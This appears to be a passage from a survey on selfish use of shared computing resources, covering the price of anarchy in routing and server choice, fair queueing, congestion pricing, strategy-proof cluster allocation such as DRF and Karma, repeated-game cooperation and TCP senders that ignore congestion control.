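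Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou modeled users who each send a fixed amount of traffic over one of several parallel links, and measured the system's performance by the load on the busiest link. Suppose there are two equal links and two users with one unit of traffic each. If the users take different links, the busiest link carries 1 unit, the lowest load possible. That is an equilibrium, but so is each user choosing a link by coin toss, because each then expects the same load on either link. Half the time both pick the same link, so the average load on the busiest link is 1.5. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that for two equal links, the average load on the busiest link at equilibrium is never more than 1.5 times the lowest possible, however many users there are. For two links of different speeds, they found that this factor can reach the golden ratio, about 1.62.

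The two users who toss coins lose only because they fail to coordinate. Once they are on separate links, neither has any reason to move, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The ratio grows very slowly with the number of links. If m users choose at random among m equal links, the busiest link carries a load of the order of log m / log log m. Czumaj and Vöcking (2002) showed in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria* that when the links may have different speeds, the worst case is of the order of log m / log log log m.

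In 2002, Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos studied total delay in whole networks with very many users, each sending a tiny share of the traffic. If the delay on each link is a linear function of its traffic, the total delay under selfish routing is at most 4/3 of the total under the best routing. Two links are enough to reach that limit. Suppose the first link always takes 1 minute, and the second takes a time proportional to its traffic, reaching 1 minute when it carries everyone. Selfish users all take the second link, which is never slower than the first, and spend 1 minute each. The best routing sends half of them over the first link, which lowers the average to 0.75 minutes.

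When delay can rise more steeply, as it does in a queue, Roughgarden and Tardos found that the ratio has no upper limit. They also proved that the total delay under selfish routing is never more than the best routing would produce with twice the traffic. For M/M/1 servers, this means that doubling every server's speed reduces delay at least as much as perfect coordination would at the old speeds. An operator who cannot control users may therefore prefer to buy faster hardware.

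### Which server to use

Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, studied users who have a fixed amount of work but can choose where to send it. Each user divides a steady stream of jobs among servers of different speeds, each modelled as an M/M/1 queue, to minimise the mean delay of the user's own jobs.

A user has found the best division when moving a few jobs from one server to another would not help. This requires the following quantity to be the same on every server the user sends jobs to, and no lower on the others:

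1/(spare capacity) + (the user's own load)/(spare capacity)².

As in the one-server model, the terms are the delay to an extra job and the delay that job causes to the user's other jobs. When every user satisfies this condition, the system is at a Nash equilibrium. The condition for the social optimum replaces the user's own load with the server's total load.

The delay that users impose on others, and ignore, is greatest on fast servers. If a fast and a slow server have the same spare capacity, the fast one is handling more jobs, so a new arrival there delays more of other people's work. Selfish users therefore send too much work to the fast servers. Kishor and Niyogi proved that, for any k, the k fastest servers together carry at least as much load at equilibrium as at the optimum. The optimum uses every server that selfish users choose, and may also use slower ones that they leave idle.

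Suppose one server can handle 4 jobs a second, another can handle 1, and 3 jobs a second arrive from many small users. Each user sends so little work that they care only about the delay of the job they are sending. They all choose the fast server, where the delay is 1/(4 − 3), or 1 second. A job on the idle slow server would also take 1 second, so nobody gains by moving.

At the optimum, each server's spare capacity is proportional to the square root of its speed. The servers have 2 jobs a second of spare capacity in total, and the square roots of their speeds are 2 and 1, so the fast server keeps 4/3 spare and the slow one 2/3. The fast server then handles 8/3 jobs a second with a delay of 0.75 seconds, and the slow one handles 1/3 with a delay of 1.5 seconds. The mean delay is 0.83 seconds, and the price of anarchy is 1/0.83, or 1.2.

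### Who gains at the optimum

At the optimum, the one job in nine that goes to the slow server takes 1.5 seconds, compared with 1 second at equilibrium. If each user sends only one job, or always has to use the same server, the optimum makes the slow server's users worse off. The equilibrium is then Pareto efficient, even though its total delay is 20% higher than the optimum's, because a job can take less than 1 second on the fast server only if some other job goes to the slow one, where it takes more than 1 second.

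Everyone can gain if users take turns on the slow server. If all users send every ninth job there, each has a mean delay of 0.83 seconds. This brings back the temptation of a prisoner's dilemma, because any one user would do better still by sending every job to the fast server. Alternatively, users of the fast server can compensate those who use the slow one. Out of every nine jobs, the eight on the fast server save a quarter of a second each, or 2 seconds in total, and the one on the slow server loses half a second. If users value time equally, those on the fast server can make up that loss and keep most of the gain.

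A high price of anarchy does not prove that users face a prisoner's dilemma, because the ratio compares totals rather than what each user gets.

### How large the loss can be

Kishor and Niyogi's examples show small losses. In one, two users each send 4 jobs a second, divided between servers that can process 8.5 and 0.6 jobs a second. The fast server gets 7.66 jobs a second at equilibrium and 7.63 at the optimum, and total delay is only 0.3% higher at equilibrium. When each user sends 3.25 jobs a second, both ignore the slow server, although the optimum would give it a little work, and total delay is 0.4% higher.

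The losses are small because there are only two users. Each accounts for half the load and so bears much of the delay their own choices cause. If the same 8 jobs a second came from very many small users, the fast server would get 7.95 of them, and total delay would be 40% above the optimum.

Kishor and Niyogi also proved that the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Their proof uses one fast server, a growing number of slow ones and a load close to total capacity. In the case with ten servers, one can handle 1 job a second and the other nine can handle 0.01 each, for a total of 1.09, and 1.04 jobs arrive each second. When there are very many selfish users, they spread out until every server has the same delay, which leaves each server with spare capacity of 0.005 jobs a second. A job then takes 200 seconds on average.

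That leaves the fast server, which handles over 90% of the jobs, with only a tenth of the spare capacity. At the optimum, it has more than half of the spare capacity, and the mean delay over all jobs is about 60 seconds. The price of anarchy is therefore 3.3. With a hundred servers following the same pattern, it is 29, and it keeps growing as more servers are added.

These cases arise only when the servers are very unequal and the system is nearly full. Roughgarden bounded the price of anarchy for many small users when even the slowest server could carry all the traffic alone. It is at most 1.21 if the traffic is no more than half of that server's capacity, and at most 2.1 if the traffic is 90% of it. An operator who keeps plenty of spare capacity can mostly ignore the problem.

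### A penalty for using fast servers

Kishor and Niyogi proposed discouraging the use of fast servers by adding a penalty to the delay that users try to minimise. The penalty at each server is the delay there multiplied by the server's speed relative to the slowest one and by a number, β, that the operator chooses. Users still decide where to send their jobs. The penalty does not slow the servers, so it does not count towards the system's total delay.

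For users who all send jobs at the same rate, Kishor and Niyogi proved that the penalty moves load from faster servers to slower ones and never reduces the number of servers in use. Delay may not fall, however, because a large penalty can move too much load. They proved that total delay falls if the new loads lie on a straight line between the old equilibrium and the optimum, but a penalty does not always put them there. They have no such guarantee for users with different amounts of work.

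With servers of speeds 4 and 1 and many small users, β = 1/2 gives the optimal split of jobs. Users then treat a second on the fast server as 3 seconds and a second on the slow one as 1.5. The optimal delays of 0.75 and 1.5 seconds both count as 2.25, so no one has a reason to switch. If the operator raises β further, too many jobs move to the slow server, and the mean delay climbs back towards 1 second, where it was without any penalty.

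For many small users, the ideal penalty would multiply delay by an amount proportional to the square root of each server's speed, but Kishor and Niyogi's multiplier increases linearly with speed. A single value of β can match the ideal at two speeds but not at three, so with more than two speeds the penalty can improve the equilibrium but not make it optimal.

### Buying hardware that others can borrow

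More than twenty universities run computing clusters partly or wholly on a shared/buy-in plan. Everyone can use the shared machines for free, and a research group can also pay for machines on which its own jobs have priority. Other users can run jobs on those machines when they are idle, so buying machines benefits other people too. As a result, users may buy too few, much as users of file-sharing networks share too few files.

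Shi, Starobinski and Orda (2023), in *Social Cost Analysis of Shared/Buy-in Computing Systems*, modelled this choice without an explicit queue. A user's job time is the amount of work divided by the computing speed available to them. Each unit of money a user spends increases their own speed by a fixed amount and every other user's speed by a smaller amount. The ratio of the smaller increase to the larger is q. Users minimise the cost of their time plus what they pay.

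If a user would spend A when nobody else buys anything, that user's best response is to spend A minus q times what the others spend, or nothing if this is negative. Suppose A is 100 for both Ruth and Omar, and q is 1/2. Ruth starts by spending 100, so Omar spends 50. She then cuts back to 75, he goes up to 62.5, and their spending approaches 66.7 each.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Shared/Buy-in Computing Systems* (Shi, Bestavros and colleagues, 2020) proves that this game has exactly one equilibrium and that best responses lead to it from any starting point. Users want to buy less when they expect total spending to be higher. As the expected total rises, their combined purchases fall, so the two can be equal at only one value. Uniqueness depends on q being less than 1. If q were 1, borrowed hardware would be as good as one's own, and users with equal workloads would care only about the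 total, so any division of it between them would be an equilibrium.

As in the commons game, users who take turns reach the equilibrium because the game has a potential function. If Ruth spends x and Omar spends y, it is

100x + 100y − x²/2 − y²/2 − xy/2.

This has a single peak, where both spend 66.7. In Shi and colleagues' simulations with 200 users, the game settled after about eight rounds, with each user adjusting once per round.

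The social cost is the cost of all users' time plus the provider's operating costs. Users' payments cancel out because the provider receives them. In the main simulation, operating costs were half of what users paid, and workloads varied widely. The social cost at equilibrium was 10% above the minimum, and users spent 64% of what they would have spent at the optimum. With much more sharing and lower operating costs, the price of anarchy (the ratio of the social cost at equilibrium to the minimum) came close to 4. If everyone buys, this ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of users.

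Part of this loss comes from the price of machines rather than from users relying on one another's hardware. Users in the main simulation paid twice what it cost to run their machines, so they would have bought too little even without sharing. The formula of Shi and colleagues can separate the two causes when all 200 users have the same workload, in which case the price of anarchy is 1.15. It would be 1.06 with the high price but no sharing, and 1.02 with sharing but a price equal to operating cost. The model includes only operating costs in the cost to society, although the provider also uses users' payments to buy the machines. Including those purchases would make the estimated loss smaller.

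With equal workloads, users would be worse off at the optimum than at equilibrium. Each would pay 73% more, and their total cost, including time, would rise by about 4%. The provider would take all of the gain. Users would do best if everyone paid 22% more than at equilibrium, which would lower their total cost by 2%. Their failure to get this smaller gain resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather let the others pay more.

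Shi and colleagues also tested subsidies, which give extra computing speed to people who buy. Boston University has a scheme of this kind, in which owners earn credits when others use their idle machines. In the simulations, the extra speed came out of the shared pool, so total computing power stayed about the same. A subsidy proportional to each user's payment lowered the social cost at equilibrium by 9%, and one proportional to the square of the payment, which favours heavy users, lowered it by 25%. Yet the second subsidy reduced the price of anarchy by only 2%, compared with 5% for the first, because it lowered the cost at the optimum almost as much as the cost at equilibrium. An operator who chose the subsidy with the lower price of anarchy would therefore leave users and provider with a higher total cost.

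## Rules, charges and repeated dealings that change the equilibrium

An operator can change the equilibrium that selfish users reach by changing what each user gains from taking more. That gain depends on the order in which a server handles jobs, the price of using it, and how it divides capacity among competing requests. People who share a server for a long time can also change that gain themselves by threatening to overuse the server if others do.

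### A queue for each sender

Nagle's proposed packet switch keeps a separate queue for each sender and takes one packet from each in turn, skipping empty queues. Suppose a link carries 10 packets a second, Ruth sends 1 a second and Omar sends 50. Under FIFO, packets get through in proportion to the number sent, so Ruth gets one through about every five seconds. With separate queues, all of Ruth's packets get through and Omar gets the other 9 a second, and sending more would only lengthen his own queue.

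Nagle concluded that a sender's best strategy under this rule is to keep exactly one packet waiting at the switch. A sender with none waiting misses a turn, and any extra packets just wait behind the first.

Taking turns packet by packet favours senders with long packets. Fair Queueing, a later method that Shenker helped design, corrects this by approximating a link that serves all senders equally at the same time. Shenker reports that in simulations it divided throughput fairly, gave senders with little traffic shorter delays and protected other senders from badly behaved ones. Both methods require the switch to identify the senders. If it keeps a queue for each connection rather than each person, someone who opens ten connections gets ten turns.

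### Fair Share

Shenker's Fair Share rule applies the same idea to the one-server queueing model. A total load of x produces an average queue of g(x) = x/(1 − x), and the rule decides how much of that queue consists of each user's jobs. Number the n users from the lightest to the heaviest. If everyone sent at user 1's rate, r₁, the total queue would be g(nr₁), and user 1 gets an equal part of it:

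c₁ = g(nr₁)/n.

User 2 gets the same amount, plus an equal part of what the queue would gain if everyone except user 1 went up to user 2's rate:

c₂ = c₁ + [g(r₁ + (n − 1)r₂) − g(nr₁)]/(n − 1).

The same calculation applies to each remaining user in turn, with one fewer person sharing each increase. A user's congestion never depends on how far heavier users exceed that user's rate.

A server can produce this division with priority classes. It always works on the highest class that has jobs waiting, and interrupts a lower-class job when a higher-class one arrives. The table shows how jobs fall into the classes for four example users with rates of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 jobs a second.

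| User | Class A (highest) | Class B | Class C | Class D | Mean delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ = 0.05 | | | | 1.3 |
| 2 | r₁ = 0.05 | r₂ − r₁ = 0.05 | | | 1.6 |
| 3 | r₁ = 0.05 | r₂ − r₁ = 0.05 | r₃ − r₂ = 0.1 | | 2.5 |
| 4 | r₁ = 0.05 | r₂ − r₁ = 0.05 | r₃ − r₂ = 0.1 | r₄ − r₃ = 0.1 | 3.8 |

User 1's jobs wait only behind other class A jobs, and no user can add more than r₁ jobs a second to that class. Under FIFO, all four users would have a mean delay of 2.9 seconds, which would rise to 20 seconds if user 4 doubled their rate. Under Fair Share, the same increase would raise user 4's delay to about 30 seconds but would not affect the other three users' delays.

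Shenker proved several theorems about what a service rule can guarantee, whatever the users' preferences between speed and delay. They cover rules that treat all users alike and never leave the server idle while jobs are waiting. The rules must also be monotonic, which roughly means that users who send more get longer queues themselves and never shorten anyone else's. No such rule makes every Nash equilibrium Pareto optimal. Fair Share does guarantee the following:

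- There is exactly one Nash equilibrium.
- Users who have chosen their best rate never prefer another user's combination of rate and congestion to their own.
- Users reach the equilibrium by any reasonable method of trial and error, and quickly once they are near it. Someone who anticipates the others' reactions gains no advantage.
- Nobody's congestion is ever worse than it would be if all the users sent at that person's rate.

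FIFO guarantees none of these properties, and Shenker found that Fair Share is the only monotonic rule that guarantees any of them.

When users are identical, Fair Share also achieves full efficiency. In the earlier one-server example, a job is worth 1 and each second of delay reduces its value by 1/4. Starting from equal rates, a user who sends slightly more bears the whole resulting increase in the queue, which is 1/(1 − R)² per unit of extra rate at a total load of R. The user stops raising the rate when a quarter of that increase equals 1, which happens at R = 0.5, the social optimum. The total benefit is then 0.25 for either ten or a hundred users, compared with 0.128 for ten and 0.021 for a hundred under FIFO.

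With ten users at the optimum, each has a payoff of 0.025. A user who doubles their rate raises their own payoff to 0.044 under FIFO but lowers it to 0.019 under Fair Share.

Under Fair Share, users with different preferences still end up worse off than they could be, because it protects light users from heavy ones but not the reverse. Suppose each second of delay lowers Ruth's payoff by 1/4 and Omar's by only 1/16. Ruth settles at a rate of 0.25 and Omar at 0.5. If Ruth cut her rate to 0.24, her payoff would fall by only 0.0004 and Omar's would rise by 0.0072. Moving a little of the queue from her jobs to his could then leave both better off, but Ruth has no reason to cut her rate first.

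Shenker showed that a server can avoid this loss if it is allowed to stand idle while jobs wait. Cooperative users could avoid it too, but Shenker thought it risky to rely on them. They would all have to run the same rate-control program, which would hold back new applications, and a few cheats could spoil the arrangement. Under Fair Share, each user can experiment freely and keep whatever rate works best.

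### Charging for use

A charge can make users take account of the delay they cause. Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. In the two-user commons game, Ruth and Omar each take 1/4 of the server at the optimum. Each further unit Ruth takes reduces the idle fraction by one unit and so lowers Omar's payoff by 1/4, his share. If the operator charges 1/4 per unit, Ruth's payoff becomes s(1 − t − s) − s/4, and her best response falls from (1 − t)/2 to (3/4 − t)/2. In the only working equilibrium, each then takes 1/4.

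Before the charge, light use by both users is worth 18 to each, in the units of the original table. The charge of 9 leaves each with 9, less than the 16 each got from overuse without a charge. Although the server works better, its users are worse off, so they have good reason to oppose the charge if the operator keeps the money.

The users get the full 18 if the operator gives each user the other's payment. Splitting the revenue equally doesn't work as well, because each user gets back half of what they pay. A charge of 1/4 then amounts to 1/8, and each user takes 7/24 of the server. The operator would have to charge 1/2 to bring each user's share back to 1/4. A refund proportional to each user's own payments would cancel the charge.

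The problem of who keeps the revenue grows with the number of users. For n users, the right charge is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 0.45 for ten. After paying it, each of the ten keeps 2.5 thousandths, compared with 8.3 thousandths under overuse and 25 thousandths if the operator returns the money.

The operator also has to know the right charge. If it stayed at 1/4 as the number of users rose from two to ten, the load would settle at 68% of capacity instead of 50%. Kishor and Niyogi's penalty on fast servers collects no money, but its operator has the same difficulty choosing β.

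### A market for packets

Users can supply some of this information by bidding. MacKie-Mason and Varian (1993), in *Pricing the Internet*, proposed a "smart market" for network traffic as the US government prepared to stop funding the main American network. At the time, organisations paid a flat fee for a connection and nothing per packet. When the network was full, it delayed or dropped packets regardless of their value, so a copy of a game could get through ahead of a video of a heart operation.

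In the smart market, each packet carries a bid, the most its sender would pay to have it delivered promptly. The network admits the packets with the highest bids and charges their senders the same price for each packet, set by the highest rejected bid. When there is room for every packet, the price is close to zero.

Suppose a link has room for three packets, and five people each want to send one. The packets are worth 9, 7, 5, 4 and 1 cents to their senders. If everyone bids honestly, the first three get through and their senders each pay 4 cents, the highest losing bid. The sender of the 5-cent packet would gain nothing by bidding more, and would miss the chance to send it for 4 cents by bidding less than that. If the sender of the 4-cent packet bid 6 cents, it would get through, but the sender would pay 5 cents, more than it is worth. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy.

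This argument assumes that each person's bids affect only one packet. If the same person owned the packets worth 7 and 4 cents, they could withdraw the 4-cent packet, which was not going to get through anyway. The price would fall from 4 cents to 1, saving them 3 cents on the other packet. On a network with thousands of senders, one person's bids would usually change the price very little.

The operator can also use prices to decide when to expand. If users will pay more to send one more packet than it costs to add the capacity for it, expansion is worthwhile, and the congestion charges can fund it. MacKie-Mason and Varian expected people who send only email to pay almost nothing, since email can wait until the network is less busy. In response to concerns about poorer users, they said a government could give those users vouchers.

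The practical difficulties were large. A one-minute phone call needs one billing record, but the same amount of data would fill about 2,500 typical packets, so MacKie-Mason and Varian suggested billing from a sample of perhaps one packet in a thousand. A high bid also buys only priority over lower bids, not a guaranteed arrival time. Many of their colleagues disliked prices that varied, too. MacKie-Mason and Varian answered that resellers could absorb the risk. If an hour of video conferencing might cost $50 or $200 depending on traffic, a reseller could offer it at a fixed $100.

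They also described a simpler plan that required few changes to the network. Customers would choose between full service and a cheaper interruptible service, which the provider would cut off when its equipment was overloaded. A customer on the interruptible service could not pay extra to send one urgent message.

Organisations can also use prices internally. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, a 2026 paper on sharing a computing cluster, cites Google's internal Quota Marketplace, which uses prices that change with demand to allocate shared resources for training AI models.

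Users can exploit prices that react quickly. Many allocation programs use shadow prices, internal numbers that rise as a resource runs short, and weigh them against the value of each request. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) found that programs that adjust these prices immediately after each round of use do very well with honest users. But strategic users can predict and exploit the adjustments, which causes severe losses and misallocates scarce equipment such as graphics processors (GPUs). A team might, for example, wait for the shadow price to fall and then request a large amount at once.

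### Asking users what they need

Many clusters divide their machines according to what people say they need. Suppose a cluster has 12 processors, Ruth needs 6 and Omar needs 12. If the scheduler divides them in proportion to stated needs, Ruth gets 4 and Omar gets 8. If Ruth says she needs 12, she gets 6. Omar can then claim 24 to get 8 again, and before long their claims carry no information about their actual needs.

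People also misstate their needs by mistake. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a study of how to allocate shared research computers in Britain, notes that users may overstate how long a job will run, either to gain priority or because they don't know. It recommends treating this padding as a permanent feature of such systems and designing for it.

A rule is strategy-proof if no user can gain by misreporting their needs, whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. For a single resource, max-min fairness is strategy-proof. It raises everyone's allocation together and stops raising a person's once they have all they asked for. Ruth and Omar get 6 processors each, and Omar cannot get more by claiming 24. If Ruth needed only 4, Omar would get 8.

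Jobs usually need several resources at once. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to this case. A user's dominant share is their largest share of any one resource, and DRF keeps users' dominant shares as equal as it can.

In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ruth's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is her dominant resource. Each of Omar's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, which makes processors his, at 1/3 per task. If Ruth runs x tasks and Omar runs y, equal dominant shares require

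2x/9 = y/3,

and the processors run out when x + 3y = 9. The solution is x = 3 and y = 2. Ruth gets 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, and Omar gets 6 processors and 2 gigabytes, so each has two thirds of their dominant resource. If they had split the cluster into equal halves, Ruth could have run only two whole tasks and Omar one.

Suppose Omar claims that each task needs 4 processors. DRF then gives him enough for one and a half such tasks, or 6 processors and 1.5 gigabytes of memory. He has as many processors as before but too little memory to run two of his tasks. If he instead claims that each task needs 2 gigabytes, he gets 2 gigabytes more than he can use and no extra processors.

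The second lie would help Omar under a market. Ghodsi and colleagues compared DRF with a rule that gives each user half of each resource and calculates the trades they would make at competitive prices. With honest reports, Omar ends up with 55% of the processors. If he claims to need 2 gigabytes per task, he gets 60%, enough to run 1.8 tasks on average instead of 1.64. When both users were honest, the market used more of the cluster than DRF, so DRF's resistance to lying comes with some loss of output.

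DRF's protection also depends on the scheduler being able to hand out fractions of a task. Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, found that users can gain by inflating their demands when the scheduler has to allocate whole tasks. Suppose Omar and Ruth share 10 processors and each has many one-processor tasks. If both are honest, they get 5 each. If Omar claims his work is a single task needing 6 processors, and the scheduler breaks ties in favour of the larger task, it serves him first. He gets 6 and Ruth gets 4. Metin's alternative calculates fractional allocations first and rounds them down to whole tasks, which would leave Omar with nothing here.

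A fair division may also produce far less total benefit than is possible. Suppose Ruth's work uses equal fractions of the processors and the memory, Omar's uses only processors and a third person's uses only memory. DRF gives each of them a dominant share of one half, or 1.5 in total. Without Ruth, the other two would each have a dominant share of 1, or 2 in total. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) proved in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that DRF can do poorly by this measure, as can every rule that is strategy-proof, that leaves nobody worse off than with an equal split, or that leaves nobody envious of another's allocation.

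### Files that several people read

A cache keeps frequently used files in fast memory. Unlike processor time, a cached file can serve a second reader using almost no extra resources, which lets users free-ride.

Suppose a cache has room for two files of equal size, and Ruth and Omar are each entitled to half of it. They each read the same shared file 10 times a second and a private file of their own 6 times a second. If both are honest, the shared file uses half of each person's allowance, and each uses the other half to cache half of their private file. Each then gets 13 fast reads a second.

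If Ruth pretends that she doesn't need the shared file, Omar has to use his whole allowance to cache it. Ruth caches all of her private file, reads the shared one anyway and gets 16 fast reads to his 10. If both pretend, nobody caches the shared file and each gets 6. This is a game of chicken, because a person who expects the other to pretend does better by caching the shared file.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2016) proved in *FairRide* that no rule for sharing a cache can be both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient while also giving each user at least as much as a private cache of their own would. A rule can be strategy-proof and guarantee each user that minimum only if it blocks some people from reading files that are already in the cache.

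The FairRide policy sometimes blocks people from reading a file if they have not contributed any of their allowance to it. When one person has contributed, it blocks a non-contributor on half of their reads. If Ruth free-rides, she gets 6 fast reads from her private file and 5 from the shared one, or 11 in all, less than the 13 she would get by contributing. The policy is inefficient because it also blocks honest users. Someone who rarely needs a file, and uses their allowance for other files, has to wait for it even though letting them read it would not harm anyone else. In practice, FairRide delays blocked reads instead of refusing them.

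### Credits for what users give up

Max-min fairness takes no account of past use, so a scheduler that reapplies it every few minutes treats someone who has left their machines to others all week the same as someone who has used theirs constantly. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three users with the same average demand share six units of a resource in each of five periods. Repeated max-min gives them 10, 9 and 5 units in total. The third user gets the least because most of their demand comes in the last two periods, when the other two are also busy.

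Karma keeps a balance of credits for each user. It guarantees each user part of their fair share and pools the rest, along with any guaranteed units that users don't need. Users spend one credit for each unit they take from the pool and earn one whenever someone borrows a unit they gave up. Each user also receives a fixed number of credits each period for their contribution to the pool. When there isn't enough in the pool, the users with the most credits go first.

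In the example, each of three users starts with 6 credits and is guaranteed one unit per period. By the fourth period, the third user has 11 credits and the others have 6 and 7. Everyone wants more than their guarantee, so the third user, who has the most credits, gets all three units in the pool. After the fifth period, each user has received 8 units.

Vuppalapati and colleagues proved that users cannot increase their total useful allocation by overstating their needs, if every user's entire share goes into the pool. A user who claims an unneeded unit spends a credit on it and has lower priority later. Understating can help, because it saves credits for a period of heavier competition, but it can increase a user's total by at most 50%. To be sure of any gain, the user would have to know everyone's future demands. A user who guesses wrong can lose much more than they could have gained, and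 this loss grows with the number of users.

Zahedi and Freeman (*Credit Fairness*, 2026) point out that Karma can still leave users with less than they would have had by keeping their own machines, unless it guarantees them their full share. They propose a stricter standard under which users who lend capacity have first claim on an equal amount later. They prove that no rule that ignores users' identities can meet this standard while being both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient.

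In the proof, three users each contribute one unit per round. The first needs 1, 2, 0, 0 and 3 units over five rounds. If that user is honest, any efficient rule that meets the standard provides 4 units in total. If the user claims to need nothing in the first round, someone else borrows the unit and has to repay it. The user loses 1 unit at first but receives 1.5 in the second round and 3 in the fifth, for a total of 4.5. As with Karma, gaining this way takes foresight. Zahedi and Freeman's own rule, LendRecoup, repays lenders and is efficient, and no user can gain in the current round by lying.

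Both models assume that a need disappears if the system doesn't meet it at once, but a laboratory that cannot run a job today usually still wants to run it tomorrow. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* studies laboratories whose waiting jobs form backlogs that the scheduler cannot see. The proposed rule is meant to give each laboratory about the benefit it would get if it could choose its requests freely within its fair share, however the others behave.

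### The threat of lasting overuse

With credits, heavy use today leaves a user worse off tomorrow. People who deal with each other repeatedly can create the same effect without a scheduler. Suppose Ruth and Omar play their original game every day. Each gets 18 if both use the server lightly and 16 if both use it heavily. Each plans to use it lightly until one of them uses it heavily, and then to use it heavily every day after that.

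Let δ be the weight a person gives to the next day's payoff relative to today's. If Ruth keeps to light use, her payoffs are worth

18 + 18δ + 18δ² + … = 18/(1 − δ).

If she switches to heavy use, she gets 20 today and 16 on every later day, which is worth 20 + 16δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

18 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 16δ,

or δ ≥ 1/2. She gains 2 once and loses 2 on every later day, so the next day must count at least half as much as today. The threat is credible because heavy use by both is a Nash equilibrium of the daily game.

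With a threat this severe, one accidental overload ends restraint permanently. A single day of punishment is too weak, because a loss of 2 tomorrow matters less to users than a gain of 2 today. Two days of punishment, followed by a return to light use, are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62. Shorter punishments therefore require more patient users.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. If each user expects the other to use the resource heavily every day, heavy use remains an equilibrium however patient they are. Restraint also fails if both know which day is the last. Heavy use on that day can't be punished later, so both choose it. Since both will do so whatever happened before, heavy use on the day before can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

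Cooperation requires more patience in larger groups. In the full commons game, where users can take any amount, a user who breaks an agreement to share the optimal load equally can take much more than their share. The threat of a permanent return to the ordinary equilibrium deters this only if δ is at least 0.53 with two users, 0.75 with ten and 0.96 with a hundred. The punishment also falls on everyone, so in a group of ten, nine people suffer for what one has done. The Nepali farmers Ostrom studied avoided this by punishing offenders individually.

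Hidden use weakens the threat further. Suppose other work makes the server's load so variable that Omar notices Ruth's heavy use on only a fraction q of the days when it happens. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If he notices one time in four, Ruth has to value the next day at least 0.8 times as much as today, and if he notices one time in ten, at least 0.91 times as much. He may also mistake an ordinary busy day for overuse and start the punishment.

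People who expect to leave have less to lose from future retaliation. If Ruth values tomorrow at 0.9 of today but has only a 50% chance of still using the server then, her effective δ is 0.45, too low to sustain restraint even with one partner. People who can return under a new account also escape punishment, unless the others treat every newcomer with suspicion. The threat of retaliation by other users therefore gives almost nobody a reason to limit their use of a public service with thousands of anonymous accounts.

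## Simulations and measurements of competing network senders

Network senders are the most closely studied users of a shared computing resource. Web pages, email and file transfers have long relied on the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a set of rules for delivering data reliably. A TCP sender limits how many packets it has in transit at once. It raises the limit a little after each round trip, the time it takes for a packet to reach the receiver and its acknowledgement to return. The sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and cuts the limit, by half in the classic version. Van Jacobson and Michael Karels developed this method, called congestion control, after a series of congestion collapses in 1986.

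The method also evens out the senders' shares. If two senders have limits of 10 and 30 packets, equal increases keep the gap at 20, but each time both halve their limits, the gap halves too. Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain proved in 1989 that such senders end up with equal rates. Philip, Seshan and colleagues point out in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* that the proof assumes both senders are equally far from their receivers and lose packets at the same moments.

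The basic design doesn't force a sender to slow down. The method runs on the sender's own computer, and a router (a device that forwards packets between networks) that uses first-in, first-out (FIFO) queueing still gives more of the link to whoever sends more.

### Senders that refuse to slow down

López and colleagues modelled what happens as senders abandon the rules one by one. In their model, N computers, or hosts, send packets through one router, which forwards one packet per time slot. The router can queue up to m packets and drops new arrivals when the queue is full. "Fair" hosts take turns, each sending one packet every N slots. "Evil" hosts ignore the turns and send a packet in each slot with probability p.

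The formulas are simplest when evil hosts always send, so that p = 1. Let k be the number of evil hosts. One place in the queue opens in each slot, and every arriving packet has an equal chance of getting it. A fair host competes with k evil ones on its turn, so its rate in packets per slot is

1/(N(k + 1)).

An evil host competes in every slot. Its chance of getting a packet into the queue, averaged over all slots, is

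q = (N + 1)/(N(k + 1)).

In the first version of the model, every packet that enters the queue is useful, so q is also the evil host's rate. In the second, an evil host keeps sending copies of a packet until the original arrives. It needs 1/q slots on average to get the packet into the queue, and the packet needs m more to reach the front. Any copies that enter the queue in the meantime are useless, so the host's useful rate is

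1/(1/q + m) = q/(1 + mq).

For 25 hosts, the formulas give these rates in useful packets per 100 slots.

| | Each host, if all are fair | A lone evil host | Each host, if all are evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duplicates | 4 | 52 | 4 |
| Duplicates, queue of 5 | 4 | 14.4 | 3.3 |
| Duplicates, queue of 20 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

With p = 1 and no duplicates, the game is not a tragedy by López and colleagues' definition, because hosts lose nothing when all turn evil. The link stays full, and the hosts only compete over shares, as they would on a processor that wastes no time. Duplicates add waste, which can turn this contest into a dilemma. López and colleagues proved that the game with duplicates is a tragedy if m is less than N − 2 and p is above 2/(N − m).

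A longer queue increases the collective loss from cheating but reduces the gain to a lone cheater. With a queue of 20, a lone evil host gains only 14%, while everyone loses 44% if all hosts cheat. A fair host does very badly when the others cheat, getting 0.16 packets per 100 slots among 24 evil hosts.

López and colleagues then simulated 25 hosts on slow links of 100 kilobits per second. The fair hosts ran standard TCP. The evil hosts never reduced their limits and re-sent any packet not acknowledged within 200 milliseconds, which was less than a round trip on the congested network. The rates rose and fell with the number of evil hosts much as the model predicted, though the effect of duplicates appeared only with longer queues. Fair hosts did worse than in the model, because real TCP senders slow down when evil hosts crowd the link.

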